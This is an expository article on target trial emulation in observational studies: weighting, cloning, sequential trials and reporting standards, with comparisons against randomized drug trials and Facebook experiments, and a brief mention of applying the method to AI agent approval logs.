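No interference means that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome. This assumption is reasonable for aspirin but not for a vaccine, which also protects people around the recipient. Hernán and Robins left trials with interference out of their 2016 account.

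An analyst can check positivity, at least roughly, by counting patients. They can't check exchangeability directly, because it concerns unobserved outcomes, but Hernán and Robins suggest some indirect tests. One is to look at an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. If aspirin users also broke fewer wrists, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. Another is to emulate the reverse trial, in which people already taking aspirin either stop or continue. If starting and stopping aspirin both appear to lower the risk of death, at least one of the comparisons is probably unfair. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the groups are exchangeable.

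### Inverse probability weighting

Standardization, which removed the apparent gap between two equally good safeguards, is one way to adjust for confounders. Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer in simple cases and is easier to extend to treatments that people start and stop.

The idea is to let each patient stand in for similar patients who made the other choice. If one in four patients with a given history takes aspirin, each of those who do counts as four people, representing herself and three who did not. In general, a patient with characteristics $L$ who followed strategy $a$ gets the weight

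$$W=\frac{1}{\Pr[A=a\mid L]}.$$

To see why this works, take the average of $Y$ over the whole population, counting only patients who followed strategy $a$ and multiplying each by the weight. Writing $I(A=a)$ for 1 if the patient followed $a$ and 0 otherwise, and splitting the population by $L$, this average is

$$E\!\left[\frac{I(A=a)\,Y}{\Pr[A=a\mid L]}\right]=\sum_l \Pr[L=l]\;\frac{\Pr[A=a\mid L=l]\;\Pr[Y=1\mid A=a,L=l]}{\Pr[A=a\mid L=l]}.$$

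The probability of treatment cancels, leaving the standardized risk, $\sum_l \Pr[Y=1\mid A=a,L=l]\Pr[L=l]$. By consistency and exchangeability, $\Pr[Y=1\mid A=a,L=l]$ equals $\Pr[Y^a=1\mid L=l]$, so the sum is $\Pr[Y^a=1]$, the risk if everybody followed strategy $a$. Positivity ensures the analyst never divides by zero.

In the following invented data, 10,000 patients are eligible and heart disease is the only confounder. Aspirin cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% in patients with heart disease and from 20% to 16% in patients without it.

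| Invented data | Patients | Deaths | Probability of their choice | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, aspirin | 1,500 | 600 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 2,000 | 800 |
| No heart disease, aspirin | 2,000 | 320 | 0.25 | 4 | 8,000 | 1,280 |
| Heart disease, no aspirin | 500 | 250 | 0.25 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| No heart disease, no aspirin | 6,000 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 8,000 | 1,600 |

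Without weights, 920 of 3,500 aspirin users died (26.3%), compared with 1,450 of 6,500 other patients (22.3%), so aspirin looks harmful. After weighting, each group has 10,000 patients, including 2,000 with heart disease. The risk of death is then 20.8% with aspirin and 26.0% without it, a ratio of 0.80, which is the true effect.

Real analyses involve dozens of confounders, so the analyst must estimate each patient's probability of treatment with a statistical model, and a poor model produces poor weights. Very small probabilities also make the results unstable. If only 20 of the 2,000 patients with heart disease had gone without aspirin, each would have counted as 100 people, and a single death among them would have moved the estimated risk by a percentage point.

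### Patients who stop their treatment

As in the hormone reanalysis, the analyst estimates the per-protocol effect by censoring patients when they depart from their strategy and giving extra weight to similar patients who remain. Stopping aspirin for a medical reason that the protocol accepts doesn't count as a departure.

The weight grows with each period of follow-up. If $\bar L_k$ is a patient's medical history up to period $k$, the weight in period $t$ is

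$$W_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{\Pr[\text{keeps to the strategy in period }k\mid \text{kept to it until then, alive, }\bar L_k]}.$$

A patient who had a 90% chance of continuing in each of three months would have a weight of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, by the end of the third.

Weighting can adjust for a confounder that earlier treatment affects, without the bias that ordinary regression introduces. Suppose aspirin causes slow bleeding that leaves some patients anemic, and anemic patients are more likely both to die and to stop taking aspirin. If the analyst ignores anemia, aspirin looks safer than it is because the patients still taking it are less likely to be anemic. If the analyst compares only patients with the same degree of anemia, the comparison leaves out any harm aspirin does by causing anemia. Weighting accounts for anemia as a reason for stopping without holding it fixed. But exchangeability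 must then hold at every decision to continue or stop, so the records must include the reasons for those decisions as well as for the decision to start.

### One cohort, many trials

Time zero is unambiguous when it is set at one month after a first colon cancer operation, because each patient reaches that date only once. If the trial instead admitted anyone at least a month past surgery who had never taken daily aspirin, someone who went five years without it would be eligible in about 60 different months. The analyst could use the first of these months or a random one, but that wastes much of the data.

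The alternative is to emulate a new trial every month, as the 2008 hormone reanalysis did every two years. Each trial groups people only by what they did at its own time zero, so the pooled results can estimate the effect of starting aspirin and, with censoring and weights, the per-protocol effect.

Hansford and colleagues illustrate the gain from emulating a new trial each week with an example in which 100 of 600 people start a treatment in the first week, 50 of the remaining 500 in the second, and 100 of the remaining 450 in the third. A single trial in week one would have 100 treated people. The three weekly trials together have 250, along with 1,300 untreated entries, all from the same 600 people.

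*On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the population a pooled result describes depends on how much weight each trial gets. In its example, 10 patients are eligible for the first trial and 6 for the second. If aspirin lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points in the first trial and has no effect in the second, the average reduction is 4 points when both trials count equally and 10/16 × 8 = 5 points when each counts in proportion to its size. A third option is to reweight the later trial so that its mix of patients matches the first, in which case the result describes the people who were eligible at the outset. All three are legitimate averages, but an analyst who pools the entries in a regression may not know which population the result applies to.

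Gervasoni and colleagues also object to pooling odds ratios, because an odds ratio can change with the mix of patients from one trial to the next, even when there is no confounding and the treatment works the same way. Suppose half of a group has a 20% risk without treatment and half has an 80% risk, and treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 4. The risks rise to 50% and 94%, which takes the average risk from 50% to 72%. The odds ratio for the whole group is then only 2.6, although it is 4 in each half. Risk differences don't have this problem. In real data on scaling back antimicrobial drugs in intensive care, the odds ratio was 1.68 at one time point and 5.7 at the next, and the pooled estimate of 2.53 matches neither.

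In *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026) measured the shift in population by simulating a drug for a liver disease that only gets worse. At the first visit, 25% of patients had severe disease. Among all entries in the yearly sequence of trials, 44% did, because untreated patients entered again after their disease had progressed. When the drug worked equally well in everyone, the sequence produced the same result as a single trial. When the drug halved the risk in mild disease but reduced it by only a tenth in severe disease, the sequence produced average risk ratios 4% to 9% higher than the single trial, even after adjustment for confounding.

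Reweighting the entries to match the first visit removed the discrepancy, but it also removed most of the gain in precision, which is the main reason to use sequential trials. Reweighting works only if the analyst has measured whatever makes the treatment more or less effective.

### Grace periods and clones

Few patients start a drug on the exact day they become eligible. In the aspirin example, Hernán and colleagues imagine that only five patients start at time zero, while 5,000 start within the next three months. Five people are too few for a useful comparison. A trial with a three-month grace period would compare "start aspirin within three months" with "never start". It would include all 5,000 and also be closer to medical practice.

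Nobody can tell at time zero which strategy a patient is following. A patient who dies in the second month without having taken aspirin has complied with both strategies. Waiting to see who starts aspirin before assigning patients to a strategy would bring back immortal time.

The solution is to make two copies, or clones, of every patient and assign one to the "start" group and the other to the "never" group. The analyst censors a clone as soon as the patient deviates from that clone's strategy, and weights the remaining clones to make up for those censored.

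In an invented dataset of 1,000 patients, aspirin has no effect. During the three-month grace period, 100 patients die, none of whom had taken aspirin. Of the 900 survivors, 300 have heart disease and 600 do not. At the end of the third month, 200 patients from each group start aspirin. Over the rest of the year, 20% of the patients with heart disease and 5% of the others die, adding 60 + 30 = 90 deaths. The true risk of death in the first year is therefore 19% with or without aspirin.

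An analyst who groups patients by whether they eventually took aspirin finds 50 deaths among the 400 who did (12.5%) and 140 among the 600 who did not (23.3%). The early deaths are all counted in the group that did not take aspirin, so aspirin appears to save lives.

With cloning, both groups begin with 1,000 clones, and the 100 early deaths count in both. At three months, the analyst censors the 500 surviving clones in the "start" group whose patients have not started aspirin, and the 400 in the "never" group whose patients have. That leaves 400 clones in the "start" group, half with heart disease, and 500 in the "never" group, a fifth with heart disease. Without weights, the comparison is now biased in the other direction, making aspirin look harmful.

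The weights restore the original mix of patients in each group. Two-thirds of the patients with heart disease started aspirin, so each of their remaining clones in the "start" group gets a weight of 1.5. Only a third of the other patients started, so each of their remaining clones gets a weight of 3. The two weights are reversed in the "never" group. Each group again represents 300 survivors with heart disease and 600 without, and each has 90 weighted deaths after the grace period.

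| Invented data, aspirin has no effect | One-year risk, aspirin | One-year risk, no aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sorted by what they eventually did | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Clones, censored but not weighted | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| Clones, censored and weighted | 19.0% | 19.0% |

Cloning can't give an intention-to-treat effect. An intention-to-treat analysis would compare the groups as they stood at time zero and ignore what patients did later, but the two groups of clones consist of the same people. Without censoring, each group would have the same 190 deaths, and the risk ratio would be exactly 1 whatever aspirin's effect. The groups differ only after the analyst censors clones that have departed from their strategies, so the result always estimates the effect of following a strategy.

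Cloning also works for strategies that depend on later events, such as "start aspirin if heart disease develops". Patients who never develop heart disease comply with both that strategy and "never start aspirin", so cloning lets them count toward both.

A study of chemotherapy for colon cancer shows how much the choice of method can change the result. Earlier analyses had grouped patients by how long their treatment turned out to last. Hansford and colleagues report that this approach gave a hazard ratio for death of 3.33 (1.04 to 10.65) for shorter treatment. It made shorter treatment look harmful because patients who died early had received short courses. With cloning, censoring and weighting, the hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.43 to 2.14), although this interval is too wide to establish that the two durations are equally good.

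The analyst also has to divide follow-up into periods, such as days or months. The standard version of the method assumes that treatment doesn't affect the outcome within the period in which the patient receives it. With monthly periods, that is plausible for statins but not for an operation that can kill within days. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (Tankpinou Zoumenou, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) simulated a treatment that acted within the period and raised survival by 16.1 percentage points. The standard method underestimated the benefit by 9.8 points, while a modified version, which censors clones at the start of each period, showed no detectable bias. When treatment acted only in later periods, the standard method was accurate and the modified version was off by 1.6 points. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing how fast the treatment works. Shorter periods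 make it easier to establish the order of events, but they require estimating more probabilities and make the result less precise.

### Reporting the protocol, and revising it

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them, and many published emulations left out key parts of the protocol. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, published by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues in September 2025, introduced a 21-item checklist called TARGET to fix this. They drew 44 candidate items from a review of published studies, surveyed 18 experts, held a three-day meeting and tested a draft on 108 people.

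Researchers fill in the guideline's two central items side by side, one for the target trial and one for its emulation, much like the table of the aspirin trial. The items cover the seven components and an eighth, the identifying assumptions. Researchers must also report how many people were eligible, how many joined each group, and how many entries are repeat appearances or clones. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers might take the study for a randomized one.

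TARGET covers trials that assign individuals to parallel groups, with adjustment for measured confounders. It does not test a study's quality. A study could report all 21 items in full and still be wrong because an important confounder is missing.

A published protocol may also have been revised more than it appears. Hernán and Robins expected analysts to revise the protocol as they learned what their data could support, and to end up with the feasible trial closest to the one they wanted. For instance, an analyst might discover that hardly anyone over 80 starts aspirin, and lower the age limit. But a 95% confidence interval is supposed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and that guarantee assumes the analyst fixed the question and the method in advance.

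*Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (Stensrud, 2026) calculates how far the coverage of a 95% confidence interval can fall when an analyst chooses a model after seeing the results. If the analyst tries 16 equally valid models and reports the one with the smallest standard error, the interval contains the true effect 93.4% of the time with 200 patients in each group, and 89.1% of the time with 20. If the analyst switches to a simpler model whenever it roughly agrees with a fuller one, coverage is 92.8%, or 90.1% if the simpler model is slightly biased. Disclosing every change helps readers but doesn't restore 95% coverage.

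Stensrud's remedy is to split the patients at random before anyone looks at the data. The analyst explores one part, the specification sample, to settle the protocol, then applies the protocol once to the other part. He suggests 10% to 20% of the patients is probably enough for the specification sample in studies of more than 1,000 people. Setting aside that share makes the final confidence interval about 5% to 12% wider, which is a minor loss of precision in a large database but a serious one when the outcome is rare.

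Some revisions don't require splitting the data. If the analyst changes the outcome only because the database doesn't contain the original one, the interval remains valid. It also remains nearly valid if almost any sample would have led to the same protocol. Even with splitting, an analyst can use the first part of the data to find the outcome on which a treatment looks best and report only that one. The interval would be valid, but the choice of question would be selective. And if the team has already studied the same patients for an earlier paper, the second part is not really new to them.

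These losses of coverage are small next to the error that a missing confounder can cause.

### Missing data

Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025), leading advocates of target trial emulation, write in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* that it resolves problems caused by incorrect design but not those caused by limitations of the data. If the records don't mention heart disease, an analyst can align eligibility, assignment and time zero perfectly and still wrongly conclude that aspirin increases the risk of death.

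Besides confounders, records may lack the data needed to identify who was treated or who was eligible. People can buy aspirin without a prescription, so some patients recorded as untreated will have been taking it. Hernán and Robins also describe a database that records mammograms for billing but not their results. An analyst who wanted to exclude women with suspicious results would have to emulate a different trial or give up.

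Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, accepts that target trial emulation is very useful for designing a single study when the necessary data exist and adjustment can control confounding. He objects to treating it as the starting point for causal inference in general, which usually draws on many kinds of studies in different populations. An emulation that adjusts for an inadequate set of confounders may deserve less trust than several studies of other designs that are unlikely to share the same errors.

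Writing the protocol is useful even when the data are insufficient, because it shows which information is missing. Hernán and Robins point out that researchers who can influence an organization's record-keeping can use a target trial to decide what it should record and to justify the expense.

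## 2019 to 2026: estimates from records checked against randomized experiments

Researchers checked the hormone therapy reanalysis against one randomized trial. Since then, they have made the same kind of comparison for dozens of drug trials and hundreds of advertising experiments on Facebook. The Facebook studies are the closest precedent for studies of agent deployment records, since both rely on logs that a company collects while running its own product.

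### Thirty-two drug trials repeated in insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, emulated 32 drug trials using three American databases of health insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. The team deliberately chose trials that were promising to emulate, requiring that the claims record the treatments, the outcome and the main confounders, and cover enough patients to match the trial's statistical power.

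For each trial, the team registered a protocol before comparing outcomes between the treatments. It then used more than 100 characteristics to match patients starting one drug with similar patients starting the other. Ten trials had a placebo group, which doesn't exist in ordinary care, so the team substituted patients starting a different drug that should have had no effect on the outcome.

There is no single definition of agreement between a trial and its emulation, so the team set three tests in advance. The first was whether both studies supported the same conclusion about statistical significance. The second was whether the emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. The third divides the gap between the two estimates by its standard error:

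$$z=\frac{\hat\theta_{\text{trial}}-\hat\theta_{\text{records}}}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{trial}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{records}}}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and $\hat\sigma^2$ is its variance. The studies agree if $z$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which means chance alone could plausibly produce the gap.

| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Randomized trial | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
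|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER, diabetes drug | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 0.57 | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) |
| SAVOR-TIMI, diabetes drug | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | 0.65 | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) |
| CAROLINA, diabetes drug | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | 0.92 | 0.91 (0.79–1.05) |
| DAPA-CKD, kidney disease drug | 0.61 (0.51–0.72) | 0.41 | 0.80 (0.52–1.26) |
| IMPACT, inhalers for chronic lung disease | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04–1.23) |

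In the LEADER emulation, adjustment removed most of a large bias. The DAPA-CKD emulation shows a weakness of the third test. It passed largely because its interval was so wide, running from a halving of risk to an increase of a quarter.

Overall, 75% of the emulations passed the test of statistical significance, 66% the test of the estimate and 75% the test of the standardized difference. The correlation between the trials' and emulations' results was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but removing one or two outlying trials could move it anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

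The average gap between trial and emulation was close to zero, so the records did not consistently make the drugs look better or worse than the trials did. Individual gaps were often large, though. 95% of them should fall between −0.38 and 0.39 on the logarithmic scale, so one study's hazard ratio could be a third lower or almost 50% higher than the other's. Sampling error in both studies accounts for some of that spread.

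The team could have known the results of 30 of the trials before it started work. For the other two, CAROLINA and a second trial, it registered its protocol and produced its estimate before the trial's results were public. Both estimates passed all three tests, although the second trial's interval was wide enough (0.59 to 2.79) to make agreement easy.

### When trial and records answer different questions

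Wang and Schneeweiss also divided the trials into 16 whose designs could be reproduced closely with claims data and 16 whose designs could not. In the closer group, the correlation was 0.93, and the emulations passed the three tests 94%, 88% and 88% of the time. In the other group, the correlation was 0.53, and the pass rates were 56%, 50% and 69%.

Three of the less faithful emulations concerned drugs that prevent blood clots after a heart attack or similar emergency. In the trials, patients began treatment in hospital. Insurance claims don't list drugs that hospitals give to inpatients, so the emulations began at the first prescription after discharge and left out everyone who had died before then. The trials suggested that the drugs began to work while many patients were still in hospital, so the emulations missed part of the benefit.

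Participants in IMPACT had to stop their usual maintenance treatment on the day of randomization, which can make lung disease flare up temporarily. Doctors in ordinary practice rarely switch patients that way. The trial's hazard ratio of 0.85 may therefore partly reflect the effect of withdrawing the old treatment, which the database study did not measure. Both results could be correct, even though only the trial favored the drug, because the two studies may have estimated different effects.

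This complicates judging an emulation by whether it matches a trial's result. Slides from Duke University (2022) describe copying an existing trial and emulating a hypothetical one as fundamentally different tasks. An analyst who designs a target trial around the available records would not specify that treatment starts in hospital if the records can't show it. The 16 closer emulations are then the fairer guide to how well the method works in normal use. But the team classified the emulations after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find a split that makes the method look more accurate.

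Heyard and colleagues later examined the gaps between trial and emulation results in the 29 pairs with usable hazard ratios, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*. Three of eight candidate features explained a substantial share of the variation: starting treatment in hospital, withdrawing maintenance treatment at randomization, and a delayed drug effect. A delayed effect matters because patients in ordinary care often stop a drug early. In the three emulations with delayed effects, the typical patient stayed in the analysis for 4 to 18 months, compared with 24 to 36 months in the trials. With eight features and only 29 pairs, the analysis is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

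Design differences don't explain every error. For three of the diabetes trials, the emulations replaced the placebo with a drug from a much cheaper class, and claims contain little information about patients' income. The trials gave hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, while the emulations gave 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81. All three errors made the newer, more expensive drug look protective, as one would expect if wealthier patients were both healthier and more likely to get it.

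The team's built-in checks would not have caught this. The team examined 35 control outcomes, for which earlier research had established whether the drug raised, lowered or did not affect the risk, and 83% came out as expected. The SAVOR-TIMI emulation passed its check but missed the trial's result by a wide margin. Five of the six emulations that failed a check agreed well with their trials.

### A wider sample, with the answers already known

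Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the emulations' estimates and the trials' was 0.58 across all the comparisons and 0.83 across the 62 that met criteria for close emulation. In 59% of the comparisons, the emulation's estimate was within 20% of the trial's. On average the two estimates again hardly differed, with a ratio of 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03).

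Older drug studies, which mostly did not try to copy a particular trial, also agreed well with randomized results on average but were often unreliable individually. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analyzed 29 reviews and found a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and randomized estimates. But 43% of the comparisons showed what the study classed as an extreme difference, and in 18% the two estimates differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

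Published comparisons may also look better than typical practice. Every emulation in the 2026 review was done after the trial it imitated, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. A team that knows the trial's result can adjust its analysis until the two match, or leave a failed emulation unpublished. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review, by Hemkens and colleagues, of observational studies that appeared before the corresponding trials. Across 16 comparisons, those studies exaggerated how well treatments prevented death by a ratio of 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65). Few of them would have had the safeguards of a target trial protocol, so the figure probably overstates the error of a careful emulation, but it is still a reason not to judge the method only by cases where the analyst could look up the trial's result.

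### Four ways to adjust for the same missing information

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, tested whether better statistical models would close the remaining gap between estimates from records and the results of randomized trials. They used British primary care records linked to hospital and death records to emulate trials of two heart failure drugs whose effects on survival were already known. Beta-blockers reduce deaths, while digoxin made no difference to deaths in its one major trial.

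Fan and colleagues emulated a new trial every month from 2010 to 2015, enrolling patients who had not taken the drug in the past year, and adjusted for confounding in four ways. Matching paired each patient who started the drug with one who didn't but was similar on 39 characteristics. Inverse probability weighting used the same characteristics. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation combined a model of who gets the drug with a model of who dies, and only one of the two has to be right. The fourth method used a deep learning model whose input was each patient's entire recorded history instead of a list of characteristics that researchers had chosen.

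| Effect on death within two years (95% interval) | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Records, unadjusted | 1.13 (1.06–1.21) | 2.05 (1.92–2.20) |
| Matching | 1.03 (0.93–1.13) | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) |
| Inverse probability weighting | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 2.30 (2.04–2.60) |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 1.28 (1.25–1.30) |
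| Deep learning | 1.16 (1.03–1.28) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

The last two rows are risk ratios and the other estimates from records are hazard ratios, but the difference between the two measures is far too small to explain the disagreement. None of the methods showed the benefit of beta-blockers, and digoxin appeared to increase mortality under every method. Estimates from inverse probability weighting were further from the trial results than unadjusted estimates.

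Fan and colleagues also simulated treatments and deaths for the same patients, with a true ratio of 0.61 and five diseases as the confounders. The methods worked when they had all the confounders: the unadjusted ratio was 1.20, but the four methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. When the researchers hid two of the diseases, the weighted estimate rose to 0.78 and the targeted one to 0.75. The deep learning estimate stayed at 0.64 because that method used the full record, which still contained traces of the hidden diseases.

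The real data probably contained no such traces. Doctors prescribe these drugs according to how ill a patient is, but more than 95% of patients had no recorded grade of heart failure severity. In the beta-blocker analysis, 58% had no recorded heart rate. The deep learning model was better than a simple regression at separating patients who started a drug from those who didn't, but its estimates were no closer to the trials. Predicting treatment more accurately doesn't remove confounding if the reasons for treatment that also affect survival are missing from the data.

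The study covered only two drugs and compared each with usual care. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison between two active drugs might have worked better, because patients choosing between them are at a similar point in their illness. They also warn against ranking the four methods by these results, because each method gives weight to a slightly different group of patients.

### Advertising experiments at Facebook

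Software companies have far more detailed records than doctors and can run experiments much more cheaply. In 2019, Gordon and colleagues compared estimates from standard adjustment methods with the results of 15 large advertising experiments at Facebook. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) followed up with 663 experiments, about 7.9 billion user records and more than 5,000 facts about each user.

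In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which could not. The ad appeared only if it won an automatic auction against other advertisers, so in the typical experiment 23% of the test group never saw it. To imitate a company that had run no experiment, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, adjusting for differences between them.

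They measured an ad's effect as lift, the percentage by which it raised the share of viewers who took some action. One adjustment method grouped users with a similar probability of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, combined that probability with a prediction of what each user would do. Both used deep learning models.

| Median lift | Experiment | Grouping by probability | Double machine learning |
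|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Individual estimates were no more reliable than the medians. Double machine learning typically missed the experimental lift by 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final steps. In about three-quarters of cases, its estimate differed from the experimental result by a statistically significant amount.

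Adjusting with double machine learning brought the estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison was in about 80% of cases, and removed at least half of the error in more than half of them. Gordon and colleagues attribute the remaining error more to the data than to the models. Whether somebody sees an ad depends on when they open Facebook, which rivals are bidding at that moment and what the platform then predicts about them. Facebook recorded facts about users but did not keep the details of each auction, which would have required immense storage.

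The comparison may also have had a design problem that a target trial protocol prevents. The researchers grouped people by whether they saw the ad at any time during a campaign, which typically lasted 30 days, instead of fixing the groups at time zero. People who used Facebook more during those weeks had more chances to see the ad and were probably more active online in general. Some of the error could therefore come from this grouping, and a stricter emulation might have been more accurate.

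### Peer effects, where past behavior was enough

In another comparison at Facebook, the estimate from records came much closer to the experimental result. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, estimated how much more likely people are to share a web link after seeing a friend share it. Friends tend to like the same things, so a simple comparison mixes the friend's influence with shared taste. Facebook had randomly hidden some of these posts, which let the researchers measure the true effect. People who saw a friend's post were 6.8 times as likely to share the link as people whose view of it was blocked.

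Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with ordinary users who had not come across the link through a friend, and tried different sets of adjustments.

| Adjustment | How many times as likely to share | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
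| Age, gender and activity, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| All of these | 7.4 | under 10% |

Adjusting for past sharing from the same website accounted for most of the reduction in error. This one measure helped more than past sharing from 3,703 other websites because it comes close to measuring the confounder itself, a person's existing taste for that site. The full model removed 97% of the original error, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Eckles and Bakshy caution that the approach depends on people having a relevant history, so it would work less well for rare or new behavior, such as the use of a product that has just launched.

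The advertising study also had thousands of variables, including people's past responses to the same advertiser and Facebook's own predictions of what they would do, so the number of variables doesn't explain why one study succeeded and the other failed. The difference may be partly due to how users in each study came to see a post or an ad, since Facebook's ad auctions depended on short-lived conditions that Facebook didn't record.

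The size of the true effect also matters, because the same percentage error in the baseline distorts a small effect more than a large one. Even the full model in the peer study underestimated the rate of sharing without a friend's post by about 9%, which hardly matters when the true effect is almost sevenfold. But suppose that 100 people in a group would buy a product without an ad and 105 would buy it with one. If the analyst underestimates the first number by 9%, as 91, the ad appears to raise purchases by 15%, three times the true 5%.

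### The dispute over randomization

In *The Magic of Randomization versus the Myth of Real-World Evidence*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, Rory Collins and colleagues argue that moderate treatment effects need to be measured in randomized trials. They accept that records can reveal very large effects, such as a rare side effect that hardly ever occurs without the drug. But most treatments that work change a risk by less than a factor of two. Biases of that size are common in observational studies, and nobody can be sure of having removed them. A huge database makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Collins and colleagues would rather remove the rules and costs that make trials slow than replace trials with something less reliable.

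The evidence since then supports much of Collins and colleagues' argument. Nearly all the trials in RCT-DUPLICATE found hazard ratios between 0.5 and 2, the range in which they distrust records. The heart failure study supports them even more strongly. If nobody had run the beta-blocker trials, a researcher with those records would have found with four different methods that the drug didn't save lives, and might have taken the consistency as a sign that the result was robust. Nothing in the analysis would have revealed the mistake, and doctors who believed the result would have withheld a treatment that cuts deaths by about 30%.

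Fan and colleagues also point to a prominent 2020 emulation of invasive treatment for older heart attack patients. The corresponding trial's findings, published in 2024, were different.

Researchers who emulate trials accept that confounding can remain after adjustment, but they first point out that many trials will never take place. Wang and Schneeweiss give the example of combining two drugs from rival manufacturers, neither of which has much reason to pay for the study. Trials also tend to leave out the oldest patients and others whom doctors still have to treat. In such cases the realistic alternative to an emulation is often a worse analysis of the same records. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that emulated a trial of when to start dialysis. Its hazard ratios for death were 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial, while conventional analyses with errors in timing gave estimates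 in the opposite direction.

They also object to treating a single trial's result as the truth. In a survey that Wang and Schneeweiss cite, 35% of reanalyses of trial data reached a different conclusion from the original. Nearly identical trials can also produce different results. Two trials of the same anticlotting drug, one in patients with leg clots and the other in patients with lung clots, produced hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, both with wide intervals. Their emulations gave 0.75 and 0.67, respectively. By the project's rules, the second emulation failed the test of the estimate, but chance may have distorted the trial's result instead.

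The agreement rate in RCT-DUPLICATE depends on how agreement is defined. Fan and colleagues report that only 56% of the emulations agreed with their trials, but RCT-DUPLICATE's own summary reports 75% agreement on statistical significance. The 56% includes only full agreement, while the 75% also includes cases where a trial aimed to show that a drug was no worse than another and the records suggested that it was better.

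Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024), in *“Target Trial Emulation” for Observational Studies*, take a position between the two sides. They consider target trial emulation useful for designing a study, but it does nothing about unmeasured confounders, so they ask for analyses of how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Their example is an emulation that compared two Covid-19 vaccines in American veterans. People who accept one vaccine probably resemble people who accept the other much more than they resemble people who refuse both, but differences in occupation could still bias the result.

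Neither side's evidence refutes the other's. The failures are worst when treatment is compared with no treatment and the records omit why patients were treated. The best results come from comparisons that the records could reproduce closely, often between two drugs for the same condition. Comparing automatic with manual approval for agents has the advantage that both groups have a safeguard, but the comparison could still fail if the logs don't record how dangerous each task was.

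### What went with agreement

The 2026 review tested which features of its 106 comparisons were associated with closer agreement between emulation and trial. Agreement was closer when emulations met the criteria for close emulation as a whole. Among individual features, a treatment that worked without delay had the clearest association with agreement, but it was borderline after a correction for testing many features at once. There was weaker evidence that accurate recording of the outcome and a similar mix of men and women helped. In two studies that used records of American veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and neither study reproduced the trial's result.

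Emulations that used only insurance claims tended to differ from their trials in a consistent direction, with an average ratio of 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98). Those that linked several sources or used disease registries matched their trials more closely. Claims are filed for payment, so they may omit a diagnosis that doesn't affect it.

The review found no sign that emulations of placebo-controlled trials did worse than the rest, or that a well-matched comparison drug helped. This seems to contradict the usual advice to compare two active treatments. But the reviewers rated the comparison treatment as poor in only three of the 106 comparisons, so the review had little chance of detecting any harm from a poor choice.

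Wang and colleagues conclude that mismatched designs, rather than any inherent flaw in observational analysis, cause most of the disagreement. But the features in their final model explained only about a tenth of the variation in agreement, so chance, confounding and unrecorded differences could explain much of the rest.

At Facebook, adjusted estimates were closer to the experimental results when many people had not seen the ad, because there were more people to compare with those who had. They were also closer when few people would have bought the product anyway, and when the ad went to new prospects instead of people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Gordon and colleagues found that the average error remained high even in these cases.

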